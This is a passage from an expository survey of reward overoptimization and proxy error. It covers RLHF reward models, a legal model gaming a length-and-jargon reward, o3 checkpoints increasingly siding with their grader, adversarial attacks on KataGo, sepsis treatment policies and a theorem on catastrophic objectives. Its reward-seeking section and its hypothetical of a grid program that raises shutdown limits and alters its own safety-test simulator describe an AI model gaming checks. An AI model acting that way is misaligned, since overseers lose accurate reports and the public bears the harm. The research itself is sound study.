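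Wang and colleagues measured true quality as the average score of two gold models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score mostly levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. With best-of-64, the unmatched share fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

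They also examined three series of publicly released models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Structured formatting was the habit that had gained the most unearned reward from the Qwen reward model. It became 15 to 24 percentage points more common when the developers trained these models on preferences, then stayed level during later training on tasks with checkable answers. This suggests that preference training has similar effects in released models, but it does not show that the formatting made their answers worse.

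### A legal model that stopped answering

The largest fall in accuracy among these recent cases involves a simpler proxy. *Better Call Reward* trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions using a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was correct. As the reward rose, accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

Nearly all of this fall came from missing answers. The model gave an answer in the required form 90% of the time before training and only 11% of the time afterwards. When it did answer after training, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before, though the 66% figure is based on only about 35 answers.

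The model's answers may be missing because the software cut off every response at 256 tokens, not because the model learned to avoid committing itself. The model had been instructed to put its answer last, and its responses grew until they reached the limit because the formula rewarded longer text. The researchers ran the training only once and did not repeat the test with a higher limit.

The size of the fall also depends on how answers are scored. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a missing answer 0, the average falls only from 0.10 to about 0.035, because the model gave fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones. This measure may be more relevant for a client who might act on bad legal advice.

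### Models that try to please the grader

Language models in 2022 were too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward model, so Gao and colleagues did not expect their curves to cover such manipulation. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models became capable enough to do it. Small models still seem to lack this ability. When Wang and colleagues closely examined 228 pairs of answers from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, they found no text addressed to the grader.

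Larger models may be different. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue its grader's approval instead of the intended goal. This is hard to detect because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Changing what a model believes about its grader is not enough to show whether it wants to please the grader or do what users like. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the example of a model that learns that its grader prefers a certain style of code and then starts using it. The model might want to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore trained models on artificial documents stating that the grader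 wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another, then counted how often each model did what each side wanted.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

The documents described what the grader rewarded, so this result does not show that the models would find a grader's errors themselves. Doing what a grader rewards is also different from deceiving it. But the result weakens the assumption in earlier experiments that a model must happen to produce an overrated output before reinforcement learning can make that output more common. A model that seeks reward and knows about an error could exploit it on the first attempt. Gao's finding that larger models do not overoptimize faster may not hold in that case.

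### How the three claims fare

The most modest claim, that optimization selects overrated outputs, has strong support. Gao et al. and Wang et al. both found that proxy scores rose much more than gold scores. This gap would appear even if the errors were independent and normally distributed, so it does not show that stronger optimization is harmful.

There is also good evidence that true value often stops rising. This happened both with separate reward models and with methods that don't use one, though the largest model trained with IPO was at least a partial exception. The theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that limited data would eventually stop the gains even with an ideal proxy.

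Whether true value then falls seems to depend largely on how far the optimization goes. Gao and colleagues, who mostly trained without a KL penalty, found that it clearly fell. Wang and colleagues used a penalty and found that it fell little or not at all, but when they loosened the penalty in one run, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 under stricter penalties. If a penalty works like early stopping, the two results may come from different parts of the same curve of true value against optimization.

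A model can still be better than it was at the start after its gold score falls from the peak. Under Gao's best-of-n formula, the longest run, at 10 nats, could have erased the whole gain only if the gold score had peaked by 2.5 nats, or about 32 samples. Both formulas predict that the gold score eventually falls without limit, but that prediction extrapolates far beyond the data.

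## Evidence from planning, game playing and automated design

Board games and simulators give a cleaner test of whether more search corrects a system's errors or exploits them, because the result shows how good a choice was. Experiments on learned reward models need a stand-in for true value, which can also be wrong.

### Planning several steps ahead

A system can use a model of its task to look H steps ahead instead of one. For each sequence of H actions, it adds up the predicted rewards and uses its value estimate only for the final state. If the model is exact, the only error comes from that estimate, and discounting over H steps shrinks it.

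The one-step loss theorem shows how much this helps. Each extra step of exact lookahead multiplies the largest value error by at most γ. A system that plans H steps, takes the first action and then plans again therefore loses at most

2γ^H ε/(1 − γ).

Looking ahead two steps is enough to stop the drone from hovering forever above its landing pad. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, landing immediately now scores −0.98. Hovering first scores −2.96, whether or not the drone lands on the second step.

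Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to models that contain errors. Suppose the model's rewards are wrong by up to α, and its probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by up to α in total. These errors build up, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their limit on the loss simplifies to

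[2γ^H ε + αγH/(1 − γ)]/(1 − γ^H) + 2α/(1 − γ).

The proof covers a system that carries out all H steps before planning again. The table uses γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, and the last column adds a model error of α = 0.001.

| Steps planned | Exact model, new plan every step | Exact model, whole plan carried out | Slightly wrong model, whole plan carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 | 208 |
| 10 | 181 | 18.9 | 29.5 |
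| 50 | 121 | 3.1 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 73 | 1.2 | 17.0 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 50.0 |

Longer plans always lower the limit when the model is exact, but with the slightly wrong model the limit is lowest for plans of around 50 steps and rises for longer ones. Replanning at every step has a weaker guarantee because the system may keep postponing the part of the plan that made it attractive. In practice, frequent replanning often helps because it lets a system react to surprises.

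Bhardwaj and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a simulated task where a cart swings up a pole. They gave the planner a model with half the true masses and combined its 64-step plans with learned value estimates. The system performed poorly when it relied almost entirely on the longest plans, and its performance also dropped when it relied too heavily on the learned values. In another task, where a robot hand had to turn a pen, a model that overstated the pen's weight and friction led the planner to use too much force and drop it. More search inside such a model cannot reveal the error, because every simulated sequence contains it.

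A planner can go wrong even with an exact simulator. *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces* (Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg, 2019) studies tasks where a system has only noisy readings of its situation. A simple method simulates many possible situations and groups them by the reading each one produces. If readings can take any value on a continuous scale, no two are identical, so each group contains a single situation. The planner then values its later actions as if it will know the true situation after its first move.

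A drone that planned this way in fog would undervalue a slow sensor check, because it plans as if the fog will clear after one action. Running more simulations only makes it settle more firmly on the wrong plan. Lim and colleagues prove that a corrected version, which weights each simulated situation by how well it fits each reading, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible plan with enough simulations.

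### When deeper search makes play worse

Most game programs use some form of minimax search, which looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that searching deeper this way leads to worse decisions in some games, even though the program knows the rules exactly. Researchers call this game-tree pathology.

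In a simple model of game playing, every position offers two moves, and wins and losses are scattered at random, with the player to move winning 62% of positions at every depth. The program mislabels 10% of the positions it scores, independently of each other. A position is lost if both moves lead to a win for the opponent, so the program mistakes it for a win if it mislabels either of the resulting positions. This happens for 19% of lost positions, and the errors keep growing as the program works back through more levels.

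Now suppose exactly one of the program's two moves wins. If the program scores the positions directly after each move, it finds the winning move 90% of the time. This falls to 86% if it searches two moves further, 75% at six moves further and 63% at ten. Guessing would give 50%. The lookahead bound does not rule out this decline, because γ = 1 when a win counts the same however late it comes.

In real games, searching deeper usually doesn't lead to worse moves, because a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. Several scores therefore provide evidence about the same advantage. Nau found that the pathology disappeared in a version of his game where neighbouring positions had similar values. Judea Pearl pointed out that real games also contain traps that end the game early. Deeper search finds more of these traps, and the program can score them exactly. Evaluations also tend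 to be more accurate near the end of a game.

### Go positions that survive deep search

Neighbouring positions can also share an error. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports such an error in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network estimates its chance of winning from a position, and its search uses these estimates to compare moves. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

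An opponent trained only to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo loses to human amateurs, but it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. KataGo won fewer than 3% of these games when using 4,096 visits per move, which is enough for it to play far better than any human.

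KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. One trained the program in nine rounds against new attackers, and the other replaced its network with a different type, a vision transformer. Each defence largely stopped either the attacks it had been trained on or the original attacker, but newly trained attackers still won many games.

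| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Trained on ring positions, 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

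Search corrected some of the errors. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more. In the later study, one attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, about 2,400 times as much search reduced the original attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. Ten million visits also take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last part of that drop, from 82% to 72%, could be due to chance, because the researchers played only 50 games at each of the two largest search budgets.

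A likely reason is that most of the positions KataGo compares contain the same ring, so its network overrates all of them. The search finds the mistake only when it reaches the capture. Searching more broadly adds little information when the positions share the same error.

These results show how badly a strong program can misjudge a position, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. The attacker was trained with about 14% as much computing power as KataGo, and it steered the games towards positions that KataGo would otherwise rarely meet. KataGo's search failed to avoid these errors, but it did not seek them out.

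### Designs that look better than they are

In automated design, engineers often have measurements of past molecules, proteins or robot shapes but cannot afford to test many new ones. In offline model-based optimization, they train a model on these measurements to predict a design's score, then search for the design with the highest prediction. Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025) warn in *Offline Model-Based Optimization* that the search can exploit the model's inaccuracies in regions without data.

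The simplest search is gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes the small change to a design that most raises its predicted score. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, note that any overestimate can lead this search to poor or even invalid designs. To counter this, they adapt the penalty from conservative Q-learning. During training, they run gradient ascent from known designs and lower the model's predictions for the new designs this produces.

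*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compared these methods on eight tasks. The table covers the six where the true score came from a simulator, a complete set of laboratory measurements or training the proposed neural network. It leaves out two where the "true" score came from another learned model. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table gives the true score of the best one, averaged over eight runs. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches the worst design and 1 the best in a larger dataset, only part of which the methods could see.

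| Task | Best design in the training data | Gradient ascent | Ascent on the lowest of five predictions | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.944 |
| Shape of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.949 |
| Controller for the Hopper robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.391 | 2.056 |
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| DNA sequence, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.649 | 0.730 |
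| Neural network for images | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.459 |

Gradient ascent clearly exploited errors on the Ant task. It started from the 128 best designs in the training data and took 200 steps, each meant to raise the predicted score. The best starting design had a true score of 0.565, but none of the finished designs averaged above 0.293, and half scored below about 0.13. If the prediction for the best starting design rose as intended, the gap between its predicted and true scores must have widened by at least 0.27.

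On the 8-letter DNA task, the same method achieved more than twice the best score in the training data. There are only 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences, and the training data contained roughly the lower-scoring half of them, so the model had many close examples to learn from. An Ant design has 60 continuous measurements, so even 25,000 recorded designs cover very little of the range of possible designs.

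Forbidding unfamiliar designs is a poor solution, because a search restricted to designs in the data cannot improve on the best of them. Good designs may combine familiar parts in new ways. If one known robot has the best legs and another has the best body, and legs and body contribute separately to speed, a model can correctly predict that a robot with both will be faster than either.

On all six tasks, the best of the conservative model's 128 designs was better than any in its training data, but engineers would have to test all 128 to identify it. The model's median Ant design scored 0.519, below the best design in the training data. Pessimism also hurt performance on one of the omitted tasks, designing superconductors, where ordinary gradient ascent scored 0.518 and the conservative model scored 0.439.

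### Accurate predictions, poor choices

Most methods for offline design train a model to predict scores accurately, though the search needs only the right order. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, show how the two are related. Suppose the true scores of every good design exceed those of every bad design by at least m. To rank a bad design above a good one, the model must be wrong by at least m/2 on one of them. The chance of a wrong ranking for a random pair is therefore at most

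4(E_good + E_bad)/m²,

where E_good and E_bad are the average squared errors on good and bad designs. If m halves, the same errors allow four times as many wrong rankings.

They argue that training a model to rank designs directly gives a better guarantee when m is small, if the model ranks the training data well and the best designs are not too different from those data. Their ranking method, which also gives more weight to data resembling good designs, did better than twenty existing methods. But they find that no offline method, including ranking, can avoid overly optimistic predictions when the best designs lie far from the data.

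As with the drone's three routes, an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the problem. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a model can explain almost all the variation in true scores and still predict the highest score for the worst design.

They also tested 432 fitted models on tasks where they knew the true score of every option, including 15,625 neural network designs. In some conditions, R², the usual measure of accuracy, had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with how much the search lost by relying on the model. Another test copied the search by repeatedly using the model to choose from a fresh pool of designs, then measured how often a randomly drawn design beat the chosen one. Its results tracked the search's performance much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99, or 0.80 to 0.94 when limited to 120 rounds.

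Each round of this test requires two real measurements, so engineers cannot run it on old data alone unless the data include the selected designs. They also have to repeat the test after retraining the model or changing the kinds of designs under consideration.

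## When a wrong estimate becomes a harmful action

Performance loss compares the chosen action with the best one available, so it does not measure harm. A drone that never finds an excellent new route may lose a lot of value without hurting anyone. Measuring harm requires a different baseline, such as leaving the drone on the ground.

A greedy system's error becomes dangerous when four things are true together:

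- The system overrates an action that would do serious harm.
- The system is able to carry out that action.
- The action's estimate is higher than the estimate of every alternative.
- Nothing corrects the mistake before it does lasting damage.

Route C, the shortcut over the motorway, meets all four conditions, and changing any one of them would prevent the accident. If the estimate for C were 9 instead of 12, the drone would still overestimate its value by 59 but would take route A, which it estimates at 9.5. If the developers removed C from the list, the drone could not fly it. If the drone could detect dangerous gusts in time to turn back, it would lose only a few minutes.

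The four conditions are not independent, so they are more likely to occur together than their number suggests. Greedy choice favours high estimates, which makes an overrated action more likely to rank first. The same error can also prevent correction. The Go program KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before it lost its ring of stones, so an alarm based on that estimate would have come too late.

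Removing options doesn't always make a system safer. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used hospital records to train a program whose only decision was when to put patients on a breathing tube. It recommended the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. The program had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could order. When the researchers let it order fluids and drugs as well, the overuse disappeared.

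### A clean safety record

An action that rarely causes harm can look safe for a long time. Suppose a company's drones have made 300,000 flights, 300 of them on a shortcut. A flight on the shortcut is worth 12 if it succeeds, but one in a thousand ends in a fatal crash, which counts as −100,000. The shortcut's true value is therefore about −88. But there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 flights crashed, and in that case the company will estimate the shortcut's value at 12.

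A greedy fleet will then take the shortcut instead of the usual route, which is worth 10. If nobody intervened, about 300 of the next 300,000 flights would crash. There is about a 50% chance that the first crash would happen within 700 flights.

The estimate is unbiased because the other 26% of possible records contain at least one crash and give the shortcut an estimated value of −321 or lower. But a company with one of those records would stop using the shortcut, so only companies with clean records go on to cause accidents. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, a company would need about 3,000 flights on the shortcut, which would take three million flights in total at the old rate of use.

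Even that many flights might not be enough if the old pilots took the shortcut only on calm days. Their record would be accurate for calm days but misleading for a drone that flies in any weather.

### When the system also learns what is dangerous

Developers can separate danger from reward by using constrained reinforcement learning. The system receives a cost for unsafe events, such as entering a hazard, and is trained to maximize reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. It usually has to learn to predict these costs, and its predictions also contain errors.

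The lowest of several noisy cost estimates tends to be too low, whereas the highest of several noisy reward estimates tends to be too high. If five actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the lowest estimate averages 9.33. A system that trains on this number will learn that the preceding state is safer than it is.

A limit on the estimated cost causes a similar problem even when the system isn't trying to minimize cost. Suppose ten fast routes each have a true cost of 30, the limit is 25, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. Each route has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit, so there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will. The routes that appear to meet the limit have an average estimated cost of about 22.4, which is 7.6 below the true cost. If they bring more reward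 than the safe routes, the system will take one of them.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in two established methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. At various points in training, they compared each method's predicted costs with the average cost over 1,000 runs of the current policy. Both methods consistently predicted costs that were much too low.

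Their correction, MICE, keeps a memory of states where the system recently incurred a cost. It compares each new state with the ten most similar states in the memory and adds an extra cost, which is larger the closer they are. Before rescaling, the extra cost is about 3.2 for a state identical to all ten, 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from each, and 0.1 at a distance of 1. MICE also compares its predictions with the costs the system actually incurs. It increases the extra cost if the predictions are too low and reduces it if they are too high.

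The researchers tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks where a simulated robot had to run without breaking a speed limit. The cost limit was 25, and they trained each method six times for ten million steps. On the running tasks, MICE had no violations during training. Two methods designed to avoid violations completely were about as safe but earned less reward, while PID Lagrangian broke the limit with the simulated cheetah. On the navigation tasks, MICE greatly reduced violations and earned about as much reward as the other methods, or more.

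These results do not prove that underestimation caused all of the earlier violations. The extra cost raises the predictions, but it also counts towards the limit, which makes the system more cautious. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the extra cost with fixed amounts of 3, 5 or 15. The system then earned less, and it violated the limit more often at 5 than at 3. Extra caution alone therefore does not seem to explain the improvement.

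Gao, Ding and colleagues also tried using the higher of two cost predictions, the reverse of TD3's method for rewards. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They add that a network can forget a danger after the system has learned to avoid it, because new training data no longer include it. The system may then repeat the same accident. A memory of dangerous states helps prevent this.

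However, MICE's memory can hold only dangers the system has already met. The researchers suggest filling it from existing records where accidents would do too much harm, as in driving. Their guarantee is also much weaker than their results. It bounds how far one update can push the expected cost above the cost limit. With γ = 0.99 and a typical cap of 0.01 on the KL divergence between successive policies, the bound is about 1,400ε minus the total extra cost, where ε is the most that following the new policy for one step can change the expected cost from any state. If ε is just 0.1, the bound is 140 minus the extra cost, although the cost limit is only 25.

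### Doses that doctors rarely give

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but nobody is sure which doses are best. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to hospital records to look for better doses.

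The AI Clinician, a program for choosing doses in intensive care, was trained on records of 17,083 admissions. The records were divided into four-hour blocks, and the blocks were sorted into 750 patient states. In each state, the program could choose among 25 combinations of doses. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The program estimated from the records how each combination changed a patient's state, then calculated which choices had the highest expected value.

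On records from other hospitals, the researchers estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The program would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time.

Gottesman and colleagues had already found that a similar program mistakenly tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) puts the hospital death rate for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, at over 40%. The records therefore linked aggressive treatment with death, but contained almost no examples of what happens to very sick patients without it. As a result, the program estimated that a treatment doctors rarely or never gave might be better.

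Jeter, Josef and colleagues reported a similar failure in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They built their own version of the AI Clinician using 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. One patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period, but the program recommended no treatment during those hours.

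Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour blocks. Within a single block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a dose of vasopressors. The record may show the dose and a normal average blood pressure, and a program could learn from this to give the drug to patients who don't need it. They argued that the AI Clinician almost entirely ignores rare events such as sudden deterioration.

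Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the critics had tested a different program on a small part of the data. They called the single patient cherry-picked and pointed out that the patient's doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors. The critics had also removed the evidence about when to start treatment by leaving out everyone who had not received both treatments.

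The main defence was to limit the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, its recommendation matched more than 5% of doctors' decisions in the training data. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, it matched 5% or less.

The program excluded anything that appeared fewer than five times in the data, which is a low threshold. Suppose, for simplicity, that a program chooses the dose with the highest survival rate, and that a state has 25 doses with five patients on each. If every dose really saves half of the patients, there is a 55% chance that all five patients survive on at least one dose. The program would then choose a dose that appears to save everyone.

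### Evaluating a treatment policy on old records

Researchers cannot ethically test an unproven dosing policy on patients, so they estimate its value from the records. As in the refugee example, they give the most weight to cases where the past decision matched the new policy's recommendation.

When a stay involves many decisions, few patients are treated as the policy recommends throughout. Even if a policy and the doctors had a two-thirds chance of agreeing on each decision, independently of the others, they would agree on all 13 decisions in an average stay only 0.5% of the time. In the 2018 study by Gottesman and colleagues, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted towards the learned policy's score. These patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 blocks of time instead of 13, so they were not typical.

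For the same reason, a policy of never giving either treatment can get an excellent score. Only patients who received neither treatment count towards the score, and they are usually the least ill. In the original AI Clinician study, such a policy outscored the doctors in most of the 500 models the researchers built. Jeter and colleagues said this "does not pass the smell test".

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the score for never treating was misleading, but denied that the AI Clinician had benefited from the same bias, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This shows that it did not simply avoid treatment, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its advice were typical.

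The AI Clinician study also found that patients were least likely to die when their doctors' doses were close to the program's. Gottesman and colleagues showed that this kind of evidence can be worthless. They found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. When a policy never gives a drug, the gap between its dose and the doctor's is the doctor's dose, and doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who are more likely to die. The other policies gave similar results because most of the doses they could choose were tiny compared with the largest ones.

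A program's own estimates can be even less reliable. On the scale that Gottesman and colleagues used, the doctors' treatment was worth about 30, and saving every patient without shortening the average stay would have been worth about 50. Under the program's learned model, the program's policy was worth about 70, which would have required saving every patient and roughly halving their stays.

The recommendations also depended on arbitrary choices. When Gottesman and colleagues re-sorted the same patients into 100 states, changing only the random starting point, the new recommendations matched the original ones just 26% of the time.

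In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported testing their model by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Of the simulated patients, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the records. But these patients received treatments in the same proportions as the real ones, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the model is for doses that doctors rarely gave.

The two sides also disagreed about what to reward the program for. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward it for keeping blood pressure at a healthy level, because rewarding only survival could hide the drugs' immediate effects. Komorowski and colleagues answered that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that a program rewarded only for blood pressure might give harmful amounts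 of vasopressors.

Gottesman and colleagues conclude in their guidelines that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments. Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, co-wrote both papers with Gottesman, so these criticisms did not come only from outsiders.

Some later programs did not favour withholding treatment. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (2024) compared several learned policies with doctors' decisions. The doctors gave neither fluids nor vasopressors about 25% of the time, and every learned policy withheld both less often. The earlier error is therefore avoidable, but more treatment is not necessarily safer.

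None of this shows that the AI Clinician harmed anyone. Its creators evaluated it only on past records and said it was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly to patients. The failure that Gottesman and colleagues found met two of the conditions for harm, because the program overrated a dangerous choice and ranked it first, but the program had no way to act on that choice.

### A theorem about catastrophe

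A much more capable system could carry out far more of the actions it overrates. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information developers would have to put into such a system's objective to make it safe.

In this model, each policy leads to an outcome, such as everything the system will ever observe. Each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. Developers create a proxy for this reward before the system learns about its environment. The system then learns exactly what each policy would lead to and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes, not the actions that produce them.

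The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the best average true reward that a policy can achieve if it is chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward, such as a neural network with random settings. The second is the best average true reward that a fully informed system can achieve by maximizing a reward function unrelated to the true one. Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a chosen threshold between these baselines.

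This definition is closer to harm than to performance loss, because it compares the system with a useless one instead of a perfect one. But it is broad, because if developers set the threshold near the upper baseline, a system that made things only slightly worse could count as catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues use a humanoid robot to illustrate how the baselines differ. A robot with random settings falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, which would probably be disastrous.

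They also describe a program that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get even one change accepted. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading is too high. A very capable program trying to reduce outages and pass regular safety tests could therefore raise the shutdown limits and alter the simulator that runs the tests. The grid would have fewer outages until a catastrophic blackout.

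The safety of random behaviour is an assumption of the model, not a result of the theorem. The assumption makes sense where causing serious harm takes skill, but it would be false for a program that controls a drug pump, because random doses could kill a patient.

### How much information a safe objective needs

The theorem says that, to keep the average true reward at or above the threshold T, the proxy must contain at least

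(1/p) × [T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here b is the average true reward from pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability, p, is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it wanted to, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome with the highest chance.

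With T = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the part in square brackets is 3.98 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits.

| Baseline term b | Attainability p | Bits required, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | 4.0 million |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 1 million | 9.0 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1 billion | 4.0 billion |

A simple version of the proof shows why attainability matters far more than the baseline. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the outcomes fall at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, but the developers don't know which when they create the proxy. The system will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group. To make the choice safe half the time, the developers have to prepare for every group. Raising the chance that a group's top-scoring outcome is safe from 0.1% to 50% takes about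 4 bits, so preparing for all the groups takes about 4 million bits.

A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit of information, so developers who relied only on comparisons would need at least 4 million of them. But 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, about the size of a novel in plain text. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if attainability is much lower, which Marklund and colleagues think is often the case. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding program might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

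### Can the objective generalize?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Under this assumption, developers would have to judge two possible futures separately even if they differed only in the timing of one sensor reading. Real reward models depend on similar outcomes having similar values. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards are independent of what the system can attain.

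Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that assuming outcomes are independent is a limitation, and they extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and different groups are independent of each other. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance that the system could bring about at least one outcome in a particular group.

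Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If the outcomes are attainable independently of one another, the system has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one in the group. This change then reduces the requirement from 4 million bits to about 6. With a thousand outcomes per group, the requirement is about 4,000 bits.

If all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same environments, grouping them does not help. The chance of reaching the group is still one in a million, and the requirement is still 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalization will solve the problem because they find it natural to expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. For their argument to hold, however, the outcomes must also be attainable in the same environments. A broad group such as "the patient recovers"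 contains many different futures, and one may be possible when another isn't.

The theorem also covers only objectives that developers fix in advance. If they can correct the proxy while the system learns about its environment, they don't have to prepare for every environment beforehand. A system could also ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on this approach but have not worked out when it would prevent a catastrophe. They leave open whether the problem affects systems that stop learning before deployment and do not explicitly maximize an objective while in use.

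### Why a little optimization can still help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits developers can supply, some proxy that requires no more than that many bits will do better than acting without information, at some positive level of optimization pressure.

The proof starts by assigning equal probability to each of the best policies that anyone could choose without information. It then shifts probability towards policies with a high expected proxy reward, using the same exponential tilt that Gans uses to describe RLHF. The proxy is a small multiple η of the true reward plus random noise. Shrinking η reduces the information in the proxy as much as necessary.

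When the optimization pressure is very low, the noise favours good and bad policies equally, so its effects cancel out on average. The true reward still has a slight influence, so performance improves. The average true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the variance in true value among the starting policies. The theorem therefore requires that these policies not all have the same true value.

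The improvement may be tiny. Suppose there are two starting policies, with true rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, and nobody knows which is which. The variance of these rewards is 0.01. With η = 0.1 and an optimization pressure of 0.1, the average true reward rises from 0.5 to only about 0.5001.

The theorem also applies to a specially constructed proxy, not to every proxy a developer might have. If a proxy tends to favour worse outcomes, even slight optimization will do damage. The theorem does not show how to find the right amount of optimization.

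## Ways of acting less greedily

A developer who cannot find the right amount of optimization can still limit the damage from too much. Some methods keep the system close to behaviour that people already trust. Others improve the value estimates by combining several of them or by collecting feedback on the system's new behaviour.

### Quantilizers

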